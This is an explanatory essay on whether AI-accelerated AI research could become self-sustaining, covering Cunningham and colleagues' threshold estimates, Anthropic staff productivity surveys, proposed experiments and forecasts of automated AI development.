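AI can cause an acceleration that soon levels off. If a new coding tool doubled the pace of research and then stopped improving, progress would be faster than before but would not keep speeding up. It would slow again as ideas got harder to find, unless more people or chips compensated. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

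This requires more than efficient algorithms. The greater efficiency has to make AI more capable, and the more capable AI has to be better at finding further gains in efficiency. The condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

From older data, Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1, so efficiency doubles each time research effort does. They estimate that a doubling of efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. The remaining quantity is the effect of one extra point on research effort, which nobody has measured well, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

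1. Efficiency doubles, which raises the score of the next model by about 4.5 points.
2. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, the effort roughly doubles.
3. Ideas have also become harder to find, so it takes twice the effort to keep up the same pace.
4. Anything above 15% a point therefore makes the next doubling come sooner than the last.

A one-point gain is fairly small. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

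The best available estimate is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. With no other help, the next doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

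The threshold is uncertain because it depends heavily on how fast efficiency and research effort grow. The single figure assumes that both triple each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If effort also grows fivefold a year, the threshold is about 11%, above the estimate.

But the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and the survey covered only people's work, which is one part of research effort. If labour and chips count equally, as in Cotra's formula, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which is about 4% a point. Even the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff now report would come to at most 8% a point. These figures are averages since early 2025, and the latest points may have added more than the first ones. Cunningham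 and colleagues conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, but the feedback was getting stronger. METR's finding two months later is consistent with this, because Anthropic was also adding people and chips.

AI could also satisfy the condition only briefly. If training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, total compute use can fall by at most half. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", especially in work that a computer can check with little compute.

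### Measurements that would settle more

A laboratory could measure the missing quantity in the condition by randomly assigning research projects to an older or a newer model and comparing how much progress each group made. This trial resembles the swap test for self-modifying agents, with a whole research team in place of the agent. It would need many projects, because a difference of 15% is easy to miss when some projects succeed and others fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

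Another experiment would test the limit on chips by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, but AI labour could stand in for human labour. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they said that twice the researchers would add almost nothing without more compute, the scenario in the last row of the table would look more likely.

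Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish the training compute of models since 2024, their spending on people, data, experiments and AI agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. That share would be a much closer measure of AI's contribution to progress than the share of code AI writes. Companies already have some of this information. For example, the estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw at Anthropic would help determine whether the threshold is nearer 7% or 15%.

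### Forecasts of a fully automated successor

In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system that "could autonomously build its own successor". This forecast is about what the system is able to do, and a company might have such a system and still keep people in charge. The forecast is about AL5 for the whole of AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic had not reached that level for any of the tasks it measured.

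Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends the trend in Anthropic's index and calculates that Claude could be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The two published values allow very different forecasts. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same values would have passed 50% in October 2026 and would reach 90% early in 2027. Both curves describe work that Claude leads under supervision, so they can't show when people will be able to stop supervising. That may depend on the few tasks that are hardest for AI.

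Earlier forecasts of acceleration were more cautious. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. They were answering a question about speed, so their answers don't contradict Clark's. But the forecasts now look low if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, because that one company's pace had doubled just over a year later.

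Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons to expect slower progress. AI agents that optimise algorithms often exhaust the easy improvements quickly. Much past progress came from better data, and developers can make some of those improvements, such as filtering out bad text, only once. AI may also improve quickly at tasks with clear scores while remaining weak at the judgement that leads to major new ideas. Politics could also slow the work, since local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

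Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because its curves show no sign of flattening. That is weak evidence about the last stage of automation, because the hardest tasks may not be automated at the same pace. The case for slower progress has a similar weakness, because the tasks AI can't yet lead may not be a lasting barrier. AI was leading almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026, but by August it could lead a quarter of the tasks it couldn't lead then.
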